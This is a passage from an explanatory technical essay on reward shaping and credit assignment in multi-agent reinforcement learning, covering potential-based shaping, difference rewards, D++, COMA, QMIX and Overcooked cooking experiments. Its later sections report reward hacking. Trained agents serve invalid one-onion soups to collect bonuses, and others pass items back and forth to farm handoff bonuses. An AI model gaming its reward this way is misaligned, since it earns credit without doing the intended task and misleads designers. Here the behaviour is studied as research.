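Bonuses can also remove the good equilibrium. Suppose the designer tries to reduce collisions by giving each robot a bonus of 0.2 for every step it stands still. A robot that waits stands still for 80 steps per episode, so its bonuses add up to 16, ignoring discounting. When B lifts, A now gets 11 from waiting and 10 from lifting. When B waits, A gets 18 from waiting and −5 from lifting. Waiting is always better, so the robots will never move the table. Each bonus is small compared with the 10 for success, so a designer could easily miss the problem.

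### How potentials affect what a team learns

In tasks with more than one step, potential-based shaping influences which equilibrium a team finds. The reason is clearest for Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimated returns for each action in each state and updates them from experience. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping has the same effect as adding Φ(s) to the starting estimates for state s. A learner with shaping and a learner with these starting estimates behave identically if they have the same experience and choose actions by comparing estimates within a state.

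The potential is therefore an initial guess about which states are worth reaching. Under the usual conditions for Q-learning to converge, a single agent will eventually correct a bad guess, so the guess only slows learning. Devlin and Kudenko extended the equivalence to several agents learning at once, where learning may not converge to the best outcome. The initial guess affects what each agent tries, which affects what its partners experience and learn, so the group may settle into a different equilibrium.

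Devlin and Kudenko tested this with a small coordination game. The first agent chooses between a safe option worth 9 and a risky one in which the two agents must pick matching actions. A match gives a reward of 10 and a mismatch −10. They ran each experiment 100 times, with two Q-learning agents playing 100,000 episodes per run. The agents learned the best behaviour 72% of the time without shaping, and every time with a potential that rose along the path to a match. After 2,000 episodes, the shaped agents were already more likely to play optimally than the unshaped agents ever became.

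A third group of agents had a potential that was highest after a mismatch. They all learned to take the safe option, and the rate of optimal play fell to 0%. They never settled on mismatching, which is not an equilibrium of the original game. The potential probably drew them towards mismatches early on, so they learned to avoid the risky option. The loss was small because the safe option gave a reward of 9 instead of 10, but a similar failure in the lifting game would lose 8 of the 10 available points.

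Devlin and Kudenko also tried plain bonuses, including 10 for entering the risky stage and 30 for reaching the mismatch state, and those agents learned to mismatch. With these bonuses, a match is worth 10 + 10 = 20 and a mismatch is worth 10 + 30 − 10 = 30. If the mismatch bonus had been 15, equal to the highest potential in the other experiment, a mismatch would have been worth 15 and matching would still have been better. The experiment shows that a large enough plain bonus can create a bad outcome that potential-based shaping cannot, but it doesn't compare the two at equal strength.

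Shaping one agent can also benefit an unshaped partner. *Social Reward Shaping in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman, 2008) studied the repeated game, in which cooperation can be an equilibrium because players can respond to earlier betrayals. According to Devlin and Kudenko, a shaped agent in that study led an unshaped one to a joint policy with a higher average reward.

### Potentials that describe joint progress

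These experiments used games small enough for the designer to know the right answer. In a larger task, the designer must work out which states deserve a high potential. Lu and colleagues note that the ideal potential is the value of each state at equilibrium, which is the return an agent can expect from that state if everyone follows the equilibrium policies. With that potential, an agent needs to look only one step ahead. But a designer who knew those values would have practically solved the game already, so in practice the designer has to approximate them. If the game has several equilibria, it also has several sets of equilibrium values, and the designer has to approximate the right set.

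Devlin and Kudenko (2016), in *Plan-based reward shaping for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, applied potential-based shaping to a team of two agents that had to collect six flags spread over seven rooms and then reach a goal. When both had arrived, each received 100 for every flag the pair had collected, and there were no other task rewards. Each agent could observe only its own position and the flags it had picked up. The potential rose with each step of a written plan, so an agent that followed its plan received shaping rewards along the way.

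In one version, a joint plan divided the flags between the agents. In another, Devlin and Kudenko wrote an individual plan for each agent as if it were alone, so both plans aimed to collect all six flags. Over 30 repetitions, agents with either kind of plan did better than agents without shaping, but those with the joint plan did significantly better than the rest and consistently collected every flag. With the individual plans, one agent typically walked straight to the goal and left all six flags to its partner. The pair still collected them all, but took longer, so discounting reduced the return.

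A potential built from good individual plans helped, but the agents still had to work out how to divide the labour. The better potential already included that division, because a planner with a view of the whole task had produced it. Producing such a plan is fairly easy for two agents and six flags, but much harder when the designer doesn't know how a team should share the work.

In the table-lifting task, a potential based only on each robot's distance from the table rewards two robots for crowding around the same end. A potential that rises only when they hold opposite ends describes the joint state correctly, but gives no guidance until they happen to reach it, which is the rare event that shaping was supposed to make more common. A useful potential needs to give some credit for each robot's approach and more when their positions fit together. The readiness measurement that Keddouri and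 colleagues used in the foraging task resembles the second kind of credit. In simulated robot soccer, *An Empirical Study of Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Advice* likewise tests potentials that encourage players to keep their distance from teammates and to take on different roles.

*Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) extended the guarantee about equilibria to potentials that change while the agents learn. This covers methods that learn the shaping themselves, provided they keep the required form. The flag-collecting agents also relied on this result. An agent that strayed from its plan kept the potential of the last planned state it had visited, so the same state could have different potentials at different times.

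### Why designers still use plain bonuses

Most designers ignore the guarantee, partly because rewarding events is more convenient. A simulator can easily detect that an enemy has lost health or that a robot has gripped the table, and the designer only has to attach a number to the event. A potential, by contrast, has to score every state and must fall whenever the agents undo their progress.

Potentials can also give misleading rewards early in learning. Suppose a robot moves slightly closer to the table, raising its potential from 10 to 10.05. With γ = 0.99, the shaping reward for this step is 0.99 × 10.05 − 10, or about −0.05. The robot is penalized for making progress, although standing still would have given a worse reward of −0.1. If its estimates for untried actions start at zero, those actions will look better than the one that moved it closer. The robot will eventually learn otherwise,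 but the delay works against the purpose of shaping, which is to speed up learning. Subtracting a constant from all the non-final potentials can fix this, but the designer then has to choose the constant.

The reported benefits are also modest in at least one large single-agent task. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) note that robotics has mostly relied on standard shaping. When they tested the potential-based form on a humanoid robot, it sped up learning only marginally, but it was considerably less sensitive to the scale of the rewards and so easier to tune. This could matter more in a team, where a designer may have many more scales to set, though the experiment had only one robot.

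Even designers who start from potentials don't always meet the conditions for the guarantee. *SAT-MARL* (Ritz, Phan and colleagues, 2020) trained up to eight agents in a simulated factory, using changes in a potential as rewards for finishing tasks and as penalties for collisions and other violations. Most of its experiments computed the shaping with γ = 1, while the agents learned with γ = 0.95. With matching discount factors, an agent in a state with a potential of 10 would lose 0.5 for each step it stayed there, but in these experiments it lost nothing. The mismatch makes staying in high-potential states more attractive than it should be and voids the guarantee.

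Ritz and colleagues judged the practical effect negligible, based on an experiment in which the two discount factors did match. That experiment also changed the number of agents and added emergency signals, so it is a weak test of the discount factor alone. They also point out that nobody has proved that the deep networks they used reach an optimal policy. This probably explains much of current practice, since a theorem about which solutions exist is less reassuring when the learning algorithm may not find any of them.

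The lifting game suggests another reason, besides convenience, to use a reward that alters the game. A designer who knows that the agents can get stuck waiting may want to remove that equilibrium, and only such a reward can do so. Premise 2 is right that intermediate rewards can alter the task, but some alterations are deliberate and useful. Telling these from the harmful ones is difficult because it requires knowing how the agents' choices affect one another.

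### Keeping auxiliary rewards separate

Agents can also learn from unreliable bonuses without making those bonuses part of the final objective. *Using Assistance Rewards Without Introducing Bias* (Yang, Meyer and de Nijs, 2025) does this with a method called MATE. For each auxiliary reward, every agent trains a separate policy to maximise that reward alone. It also trains a policy on the true reward, and a controller, trained only on the true reward, that selects which policy acts at each step. All the policies learn from the same pool of experience, so the true-reward policy can learn from a victory that a policy trained on bonuses helped to bring about.

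Yang and colleagues tested MATE on a StarCraft battle of three Marines against three, with a true reward of 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. The auxiliary reward counted only damage dealt, so it gave the Marines no reason to protect themselves. Teams trained on this reward alone, or on the sum of the two rewards, won about half their battles. Teams trained on the true reward alone did not learn a good policy. Teams trained with MATE won close to 100% of their battles, with either QMIX or MAPPO as the underlying algorithm.

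An earlier method, IRAT, did about as well as MATE in the MAPPO version. IRAT also trains two policies for each agent, one on individual rewards and one on the team reward, and limits how much they can differ, so keeping the rewards in separate policies seems to help more generally. But the evidence comes from one small map with one auxiliary reward, and the proof that MATE converges to an optimal policy covers simple table-based learning, not deep networks. Each extra auxiliary reward also requires training another policy for every agent.

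MATE makes a badly chosen bonus less dangerous because the controller can learn to ignore the policy trained with it, but the problem of equilibrium selection remains. In the lifting game, one policy might have learned to lift and another to wait, and each robot's controller would have to choose between them. The controllers learn from the original payoffs, so the lifting policy is the better choice only if the partner's controller chooses it more than 7 times in 22.

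## How credit for a joint result is divided among agents

A designer who adds rewards to a team task also has to decide which agents receive them. According to premise 3, this division must follow how the agents depend on one another. Much of the theory comes from Kagan Tumer and David Wolpert, who studied large systems of learning agents at NASA's Ames Research Center around 2000. They start from a team score G(z), where z is what all the agents do, and ask which reward each agent should learn from to make G high.

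Suppose each robot in a warehouse tries to deliver one parcel per episode, and G is the number of parcels delivered. The designer could reward the robots in three ways:

- **Team reward:** every robot receives G.
- **Own-action reward:** each robot receives 1 if it delivers its own parcel and 0 otherwise.
- **Difference reward:** each robot i receives Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z without i), the team's score minus the score it would have had without robot i's contribution.

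The difference reward equals the own-action reward unless one robot's actions affect what another can deliver, for example by getting in its way.

### Alignment and sensitivity

Tumer and Wolpert (2003), in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, ask for two properties in an agent's reward. The reward should be aligned with the team's score: if one agent changes its action while the others keep theirs, its reward and G should rise or fall together. It should also be sensitive to the agent's own actions. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, a longer work by the same two researchers from 1999, measures sensitivity as a ratio:

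sensitivity = (average change in the reward when agent i acts differently) / (average change in the reward when the other agents act differently)

The team reward is perfectly aligned, because each agent's reward is the team's score, G, but it becomes less sensitive to each agent's own actions as the team grows. Suppose that in a team of n robots, every robot other than robot A delivers its parcel half the time. A's own delivery always changes G by 1, while the other robots' results make G vary with a standard deviation of 0.5√(n − 1), which is 0.5 in a team of 2 and 5 in a team of 101. For the effect of A's delivery to be twice the statistical error, A must try delivering and not delivering about 2(n − 1) times each, which is 2 times in the small team and 200 times in the large one. The extra trials use computer time, not the designer's time, and their number grows only in proportion to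 the team. The calculation assumes that the other robots' behaviour stays the same, which it won't if they are learning too.

The own-action reward has perfect sensitivity, but it can be badly aligned. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* gives the example of rush-hour traffic, where every driver tries to shorten their own trip and the road jams for everyone. In the warehouse, a robot that pushes into a narrow doorway may earn 1 for delivering its own parcel but lose the team 2 by stopping two other robots from delivering theirs.

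In general, no reward can be both perfectly aligned and perfectly sensitive. Suppose G = x × y, where one agent sets x and another sets y. A perfectly sensitive reward for the first agent depends only on x. But raising x raises G when y is positive and lowers it when y is negative, so no such reward can be aligned in both cases. The lifting game has the same structure, since lifting is right only when the partner also lifts.

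The difference reward keeps the alignment and recovers some of the sensitivity. The term G(z without i) doesn't depend on what agent i does, so any change in i's action changes Dᵢ and G by the same amount. The subtraction also removes what the other agents would have earned without i. In the parcel example, a robot's difference reward is 1 or 0 regardless of what the other hundred robots do.

The gain in sensitivity is largest when agent i hardly alters the effect of the other agents' actions. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* compares this to a national economy, in which the effect of one person's work in Los Angeles is practically independent of what someone in Peoria, Illinois, does. Tightly coupled tasks, such as several robots lifting an object together, are the opposite case, because one robot's effort is worthless without the others.

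Alignment also requires the calculation to remove everything that agent i's action caused. Suppose robot A clears a blocked doorway and robot B then delivers three parcels. If the calculation deletes A from the record but leaves B's deliveries in place, A's difference reward is 3 − 3 = 0. A's reward would also have been 0 if it had not cleared the doorway, although the team would have delivered three fewer parcels.

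Tumer and Wolpert tested the theory on a problem with 100 agents, each controlling a measuring device with a fixed error. Each agent decided whether to include its device, and the aim was to choose a set whose errors averaged close to zero. They averaged the results over 1,000 runs of 200 steps. Agents with the team reward had difficulty learning. Agents did best with a variant of the difference reward that subtracts the average score over all the agent's possible actions, instead of the score without the agent. With 1,000 agents, this variant did up to twenty times better than a simple search that kept any random change that improved the score.

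As the number of devices grew, results with the plain difference reward improved only about as fast as those of agents that chose at random. Both versions of the reward are perfectly aligned, so alignment alone was not enough for the agents to benefit from the extra devices.

### A crate that needs three robots

Coupling causes a different problem, because difference rewards can then add up to more than the team earned. Suppose a crate is worth 12 to the team and at least three robots must lift it together. With three robots at the crate, removing any one of them lowers the score from 12 to 0, so each has a difference reward of 12. The rewards add up to 36, three times the team's score, because each one measures how much the result depended on that robot rather than its share of the total.

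When only two of the three required robots have arrived at the crate, the score is 0, and it would still be 0 if either left. Each therefore gets a difference reward of 0, the same as a robot that stayed in its charging bay, so neither learns that going to the crate was useful.

With four robots at the crate, the team earns 12, and it would still earn 12 if any one of them left. Each robot's difference reward is therefore 0 again, which is correct for each robot considered alone. But the rewards don't indicate which robot should leave, and if two leave at the same time, the team loses the crate.

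The difference reward therefore gives credit only when exactly three robots are present. When two are present, the team reward is also 0, so the difference reward is no worse in that case, but it doesn't make joint success more common.

### Imagined partners

Rahmattalabi, Chung and Tumer (2016), in *D++*, proposed a way to give early arrivals a signal. Their method asks what the team would have scored if n more copies of a robot had been standing where that robot stands:

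D++ᵢ(n) = [G(z with n extra copies of i) − G(z)] / n

If a robot is alone at the crate, adding one imagined copy of it changes nothing, but adding two would complete the lift, so the robot receives (12 − 0)/2 = 6. Dividing by n, the number of copies, makes the reward smaller when more partners are missing.

Zerbel and Tumer (2020), in *The Power of Suggestion*, set out the algorithm. It first computes the ordinary difference reward and the D++ reward with the largest number of copies under consideration. If the D++ reward is no higher, the robot receives the difference reward. Otherwise the algorithm adds copies one at a time until the D++ reward rises, and the robot receives that amount. For the crate, the results are:

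| Robots at the crate | Team score | Difference reward for each | Reward for each with D++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| 3 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

The early robots now have a reason to stay. With four robots present, extra copies add nothing, so D++ leaves that problem unsolved.

D++ also loses perfect alignment with the team's score. Suppose robot A can either do a small job alone, worth 5 to the team, or wait at the crate with one other robot. D++ gives it 5 for the job and 12 for waiting, although only the job raises the team's score. The higher reward for waiting is useful if a third robot usually turns up. If the warehouse has only two working robots, both will wait at a crate they cannot lift.

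*Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues, 2014) combines difference rewards with potential-based shaping. Zerbel and Tumer describe one of its methods as using the counterfactual score as the potential. This potential can change while the agents learn, so the method relies on the later proof that changing potentials also preserve Nash equilibria.

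Rahmattalabi and colleagues tested D++ with simulated robots that had to observe points of interest together, as in the rover domain. Each robot had its own population of neural networks. In every generation, the training algorithm made a mutated copy of each network and formed teams by drawing one network from each population. It then scored the team members using the team reward, the difference reward or D++, and kept the better half of the networks.

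D++ did better than the team reward and the difference reward in four tests. Two tests used 12 identical robots and 10 points, with each point requiring three observers in one test and six in the other. The other two used 9 robots of three types and 15 points. Each point required one robot of each type in one test, and three of the first type plus one of each other type in the other. The team and difference rewards struggled more when the coupling was tighter or the robots were of different types. The tests with mixed teams compared the methods by the number of times they evaluated the team's score, up to 8,000, so D++'s advantage there was not simply due to more evaluations.

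### What D++ needs to know

The crate example used a formula for G that works for any arrangement of robots, including ones that never happened. Dixit, Airiau and Tumer (2020), in *Gaussian Processes as Multiagent Reward Models*, call the need for such a formula the main obstacle to using D++ more widely. A simulator usually has one, but a company that only finds out afterwards whether a customer was satisfied does not. D++ can also take a lot of computation. With a coupling of nine, it may need nine hypothetical team scores for each robot at every step.

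Dixit, Airiau and Tumer replaced the formula with an estimate that each robot learns from the scores it observes. They used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also gives the uncertainty of each estimate, and added that uncertainty to the reward so that unfamiliar places earned more. Teams trained this way did about as well as teams with the true formula, and their performance declined only slightly as the coupling rose to nine. An ordinary neural network used instead failed once the coupling exceeded two, because the robots so rarely produced a joint success for it to learn from.

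Using the true formula was a disadvantage in one test. Points worth 5 each formed an inner ring, and points worth 15 each formed an outer ring. Every point needed three robots, and the team had time to visit only about 40% of the points. Robots trained with D++ settled on the inner ring, because any robot that left its group lowered the score. Robots that received extra reward for uncertainty eventually moved out to the more valuable points.

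D++ also needs the right types of imagined partners. If a crate requires a lifter, a driver and a camera robot, adding only lifters will not get it off the floor. Dixit, Zerbel and Tumer (2019), in *Dirichlet-Multinomial Counterfactual Rewards for Heterogeneous Multiagent Systems*, found that standard D++ failed to teach coordination in teams of three robot types, and that its score fell almost to zero with more than nine types. This conflicts with the good results for mixed teams in 2016, perhaps because the two experiments chose imagined partners differently. When each robot learned from experience which types to imagine, teams did over 40% better than with random choices, and the method still worked with 15 types.

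A person can also supply this knowledge. Zerbel and Tumer let a supervisor choose the imagined partners. When a robot finds a hexagonal site, which needs six observers, the supervisor suggests partners that do nothing, so the site earns no reward. At a triangular site, which needs three, the supervisor suggests partners that complete the group. Teams given these suggestions learned the intended behaviour more reliably, but a person had to decide which joint actions were worth learning.

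Difference rewards and D++ bear on premise 3 because they divide credit by calculation. The designer doesn't have to write a separate reward for each dependency, as long as the team's score is available as a formula and the calculation includes the right consequences and partners. The designer's work then depends more on their knowledge of the task than on the number of agents.

### Letting the learning algorithm divide the credit

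The learning algorithm can also divide the credit itself, so that the designer has to provide only a team reward. COMA, or counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, is a well-known example from 2018. During training, a central critic estimates Q(s, **a**), the return the team can expect after joint action **a** in state s. Each agent learns from the difference

Aᵢ = Q(s, **a**) − Σ πᵢ(a′ᵢ) Q(s, (**a**₋ᵢ, a′ᵢ))

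The sum runs over the actions a′ᵢ that agent i could have taken, πᵢ is the probability its policy gives each of them, and **a**₋ᵢ is the other agents' actions. Suppose two robots are lifting the crate, and robot A, standing beside them, lifts with probability 0.25. The team gets 12 if A lifts and 0 if A waits, so the average under A's policy is 3. A's learning signal is therefore +9 if it lifts and −3 if it waits. This is the averaged difference reward that worked best for Tumer and Wolpert, except that a learned estimate replaces the formula for G.

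Because Q includes future rewards, COMA can also give credit to early arrivals. Suppose two robots are at the crate and a third joins them in a quarter of episodes. Ignoring discounting, the team's expected return is about 3 if a waiting robot stays and 0 if it leaves. But the critic can learn this only from episodes in which a third robot arrived. COMA also needs information about the whole team during training, and reliable value estimates for joint actions the team has seldom tried.

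COMA has not done especially well in later comparisons. The method in *CM3* (2018) solved tasks in navigation, motorway merging and a version of draughts significantly faster than COMA, but it also used a curriculum, which may explain part of the difference. Freed, Kapoor and colleagues' method in *Learning Cooperative Multi-Agent Policies with Partial Reward Decoupling* (2021) also outperformed COMA, which they attribute partly to better use of the information in the agents' rewards. This fits the earlier point that adding separate rewards together loses information.

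Another approach is value decomposition. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017) criticises difference rewards as potentially impractical because they require knowledge of the system's state. Its own method learns a separate value Qᵢ for each agent from the team reward alone, on the assumption that the values add up:

Q_team = Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Qₙ

Each agent then chooses the action with the highest individual value. QMIX replaces the sum with a neural network that can combine the values in more complicated ways, as long as Q_team never falls when one agent's value rises. QMIX enforces this condition, called monotonicity, so that the agents' separate best choices together form the joint action with the highest estimated team value.

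The crate meets the condition because an extra lifter never reduces the score, but the lifting game fails it. If QMIX gives robot A's lifting a higher value than its waiting, it must predict that lifting is at least as good when B waits, when in fact lifting pays −5 and waiting pays 2. If it gives waiting the higher value, it must predict that waiting is at least as good when B lifts, which is also wrong. Adding up separate values has the same limitation. When both robots explore independently, the sum that best fits their experience gives lifting the higher value only if each robot lifts more than 7 times in 22, the same threshold as for robots that learn separately.

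Larger teams are also hard for these algorithms. Zohar, Mannor and Tennenholtz, in *Locality Matters*, write that credit assignment becomes harder as environments grow and often leads to "infeasible learning times". They propose a decomposition that uses locality, the fact that in many tasks an agent mainly affects what is near it. The decomposition helps only in tasks with this structure.

These algorithms divide the credit so that the designer does not have to, but they still need a reward to divide. QMIX lacked one in the StarCraft runs without intermediate rewards.

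### Counterfactual credit in teams of language models

In March 2026, Li, Tian and colleagues applied the same idea to teams of language models in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*. They trained pairs of models to solve mathematics problems. One model, the Thinker, writes out its reasoning, and the other, the Solver, reads it and gives the final answer. With a shared reward, both receive the same score based on whether the answer is correct, so the Thinker can earn full reward for useless text if the Solver would have found the answer anyway.

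To measure the Thinker's contribution, Li and colleagues have the Solver answer each problem a second time without the Thinker's text. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the Thinker's credit is the joint score minus the Solver's solo score. The credit is 1 when the text turned a wrong answer into a right one, −1 when it did the reverse, and 0 when it made no difference. Training uses a rescaled version of this number. The Solver's contribution can't be measured in the same way, because without a Solver there is no final answer. The Solver instead learns from a mixture of the joint and solo scores.

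Li and colleagues prove that subtracting the solo score leaves the Thinker's average policy update unchanged, because the solo answer doesn't depend on what the Thinker wrote. The subtraction can reduce noise in the updates, but only if the solo score is a better baseline than zero. So the Thinker's updates point in the right direction on average even under a shared reward, and better credit assignment mainly reduces the noise. The proof covers the raw difference, and the rescaling used in practice may change the average somewhat.

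They trained four small open models on 7,500 problems, pairing each model with a copy of itself. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MATH500, which resembles the training problems, and on AMC23, a set of competition problems.

| Model | MATH500, shared reward | MATH500, counterfactual credit | AMC23, shared reward | AMC23, counterfactual credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0 | 61.0 | 20.0 | 35.0 |
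| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.8 | 53.4 | 25.0 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.4 | 77.6 | 57.5 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 78.0 | 79.4 | 42.5 | 52.5 |

Counterfactual credit beat the shared reward on MATH500 for all four models, but only by 1.0 to 2.2 points, or 5 to 11 problems out of 500. The changes on AMC23 were large, but the test has only 40 problems, so one model's 12.5-point fall amounts to five problems. Each figure comes from a single training run. With a different training algorithm, the shared reward did better on MATH500 for one of two models, by 87.0% to 84.4%.

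The Thinkers may not have contributed much. When Li and colleagues removed the Thinker from three of the trained pairs, accuracy fell by 4.6 points in one and by less than 2 in the other two. The counterfactual runs also needed extra answers from the Solver and extra checks of those answers, and the shared-reward runs did not get the same amount of computing.

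## A controlled test with the same bonuses paid to different agents

Experiments on credit assignment usually compare whole methods, which makes it hard to tell how much of the result depends on which agent gets the credit. Urgun and Gungor ran a more direct test with two agents in a cooking game. They kept the task, the learning algorithm and a set of hand-written bonuses the same, and changed only which agent received the bonuses. The agents learned to make soup together when they shared the bonuses, but almost never did when each bonus went only to the agent that triggered it.

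### A kitchen that needs both agents

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced the game, a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two agents move around a small grid. To make and deliver a soup, they put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, transfer the soup to a dish and carry it to the serving counter. The task itself gives the team a reward of 20 for each soup delivered and no other reward.

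Urgun and Gungor's main test used a kitchen called Forced Coordination, which a counter divides in two, with the onions and dishes on one side and the pots and serving counter on the other. One agent, the supplier, can only put things on the dividing counter, and the other, the cook, can only work with what the supplier puts there. The agents can't get in each other's way, so the only difficulty is finding a joint plan.

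Every soup needs two agents (a coupling of two), but unlike the table-lifting robots, they don't have to act at the same moment. The supplier has to pass three onions and a dish, and most of that work happens long before the team earns any reward.

The hand-written bonuses come with the game:

- 3 for putting an onion in a pot
- 3 for picking up a dish when one is needed
- 5 for picking up a cooked soup

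By default, each bonus goes to the agent that performs the action. Putting an onion on the dividing counter earns nothing, so the cook collects the onion and soup bonuses, and the supplier can earn only the dish bonus.

Urgun and Gungor trained the version of MAPPO that keeps a separate reward for each agent, using five random seeds per condition. With the task reward alone, the average task return was 0. When the agents shared the bonuses, it was 65.6, or a little over three valid soups per episode. When only the acting agent received them, it was 0.4, or about one valid soup every 50 episodes.

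The agents in the last condition were still busy. In another five runs with the same payment rule, they delivered 407 soups, all of them invalid. Of these, 386 contained a single onion.

### Why the supplier stops supplying onions

This version of the game evidently allows the cook to start a pot before it is full. Suppose that a one-onion soup earns the same bonuses as a proper one, and that the agents split the task reward of 20 equally. Ignoring discounting, three onions are then worth the following to each agent when bonuses go only to whoever acts:

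| Use of three onions | Cook | Supplier |
|---|---|---|
| One valid soup | 3 × 3 + 5 + 10 = 24 | 3 + 10 = 13 |
| Three one-onion soups | 3 × (3 + 5) = 24 | 3 × 3 = 9 |

The cook earns 24 either way, so it gains nothing by making a valid soup. One-onion soups are also safer. A cook that has put one onion in the pot can collect another 5 by cooking it immediately, while waiting is rewarded only if two more onions arrive. Early in training, the supplier acts more or less at random, so those onions often don't arrive.

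The supplier would earn more from valid soups, but it can't make the cook wait. A typical sequence early in training would go like this:

1. The supplier puts an onion on the counter and earns nothing.
2. The cook puts the onion in the pot, earns 3 and starts cooking.
3. The supplier picks up a dish, earns 3 and passes it over.
4. The cook picks up the soup, earns 5 and delivers it. The soup is invalid, so neither agent receives any task reward.

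The first onion may benefit the supplier, because it creates a need for a dish. A second or third onion for the same pot brings the supplier nothing unless the cook waits for both. The supplier almost never sees a valid soup during training, so it does not learn to pass more onions. The fewer it passes, the less the cook gains by waiting. The agents are stuck, much like two robots that have each learned to wait beside the table.

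If each agent instead receives half of everything, including the bonuses, a valid soup is worth 18.5 to each of them and three one-onion soups are worth 16.5. The supplier also gets 1.5 whenever one of its onions reaches a pot, which happens long before the first valid soup. Valid soups still have a fairly small advantage because the shared bonuses also reward invalid ones.

This is reward hacking by a team, although one agent collects most of the bonuses. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes reward hacking that exploits a flawed reward from hacking that exploits gaps in the environment, and notes that the boundary is fuzzy. One-onion soups could count as either, because a designer could stop rewarding them or change the game so that a pot doesn't start until it holds three onions.

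### Repairing the reward with a language model

Urgun and Gungor's main aim was to have a language model find and fix such problems. The model writes the reward as a short program, and MAPPO trains agents on it. A diagnostic module, hand-written for the task before the search began, then measures which actions the reward favours and how it distributes credit between the agents. The model uses these measurements to revise individual terms of the program. The final choice among the candidate rewards depends only on the task return.

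The record of one search in Forced Coordination separates the effects of three changes. All the returns below come from a single development seed.

| Reward | Task return |
|---|---|
| With penalties for invalid events | 0 |
| With shared credit added | 110.7 |
| With credit for the supplier also added | 128.7 |

The penalties addressed the obvious symptom, the invalid soups. They made one-onion soups less attractive to the cook but gave the supplier no reason to pass more onions, so the team delivered nothing of value. A designer who watched the agents serve 407 invalid soups might well have tried penalties first.

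Shared credit produced the large gain. Crediting the supplier added another 18 points, which is less than one soup per episode and could easily be chance, since each reward was run only once.

The repaired reward averaged a return of 87.2 over five seeds in the final evaluation. This was lower than the 128.7 from development, as one would expect, because a search that keeps the best result on one seed tends to pick a reward that was partly lucky on that seed. It was still the highest return in the comparison, which included an otherwise identical language-model agent without the diagnostic module and a condition modelled on Eureka, an earlier system that rewrites rewards using summary statistics from training.

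Urgun and Gungor then changed who received credit inside the repaired reward. When credit for putting onions in the pot was shared, the return was about 68. When they reassigned that credit, the return fell almost to zero. The same failure appeared in two quite different reward programs, so it is less likely to be a quirk of the original three bonuses.

In these runs, agents trained with the plain shared bonuses had an average return of 65.6, almost as high as the 68 with the repaired reward. The repaired reward averaged 87.2 in the main comparison, but that higher average is probably due to the different seeds, since returns varied widely between runs. So it is unclear how much the more elaborate reward helped once both agents received credit.

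The result of zero for task reward alone may also depend on the set-up. An earlier version of the paper reported a return of 32 for that condition in the same kitchen, or 1.6 valid soups per 200-step episode. It gave the spread across evaluation episodes, not training seeds, so the 32 could have come from a favourable run. In that version, generated rewards raised the return to 103, and the bonuses became more evenly balanced between the agents as the search went on.

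### The same bonuses in another simulator

A later experiment by Urgun shows that giving bonuses only to the acting agent doesn't always prevent cooperation. It trained MAPPO on Forced Coordination for about 5 million steps with the same bonuses of 3, 3 and 5, again given only to whichever agent acted. The paper reports returns only as percentages of the average under these bonuses, but the standard error over ten seeds was 3.4% of that average. If one run had ended at zero and the other nine had done equally well, the standard error would have been about 11%. The agents must therefore have learned to deliver valid soups in every run, or very nearly every run.

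One likely reason for the different result is that each agent in Urgun's experiment received the full task reward of 20 instead of half of it. A valid soup was then worth 34 to the cook, compared with 24 for three one-onion soups, so the tie disappeared.

The simulator may also have made one-onion soups impossible. Urgun used the version of Overcooked in JaxMARL, a library of multi-agent environments. *JaxMARL* (2023) reports that a policy trained in this version performed similarly in the original game, where the recipe calls for three onions. If pots in the JaxMARL version don't cook until they are full, the cook can't collect the bonus of 5 without the supplier's help, and both agents have a reason to continue.

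A reward generated by a language model still raised the return in this kitchen by 58.2%, so the default bonuses could be improved substantially. But the same three bonuses, given to the same agents, led to almost no cooperation in one set-up and reliable cooperation in another. Whether a division of credit works depends on the size of the task reward and the rules of the game, as well as on which agents depend on which others.

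Many researchers also fade the bonuses out during training, which Urgun and Gungor did not do. Carroll and colleagues reduced them to zero over 2.5 million steps in this kitchen, and *JaxMARL* describes doing so over the first half of training. After that, the agents are rewarded only for valid soups. Fading might not have helped the team in Urgun and Gungor's experiment. If the supplier had already stopped passing enough onions by the time the bonuses reached zero, the agents would have had to learn from the task reward alone, and training that way had produced a return of 0.

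*LLM-Coordination* (2023) lists a return of 151.9 in Forced Coordination for a standard PPO agent trained by playing with a copy of itself, well above even the 87.2 achieved with the repaired reward. The comparison is rough because returns depend on episode length and the amount of training, but it shows that an ordinary algorithm can learn this task under suitable conditions.

### Bonuses for handing things over

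Rewarding handoffs directly seems like an easy solution to the supplier's problem. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (Sheng and Paleja, 2026) tried this in Overcooked, training agents with MAPPO and adding a bonus each time one agent put an item down and another picked it up shortly afterwards.

The bonus didn't reliably improve performance, and results varied a great deal between seeds. In some runs, the agents largely ignored it. In others, they passed items back and forth to collect it without making any more soup. Both agents took part in this reward hacking, so sharing the credit would not have helped. The bonus was given for passing items, which is useful only when it leads to a soup.

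Sheng and Paleja had better results in Forced Coordination with bonuses for onions in pots and for cooked soups, when the algorithm averaged all the agents' rewards into one team reward. Over 12 seeds, standard MAPPO scored about 281 with two agents, 284 with three and 282 with four. These scores can't be compared with Urgun and Gungor's because the kitchens differed by team size and the scores may include bonuses, but they show that teams can learn to supply and cook without anyone deciding which agent deserves each bonus.

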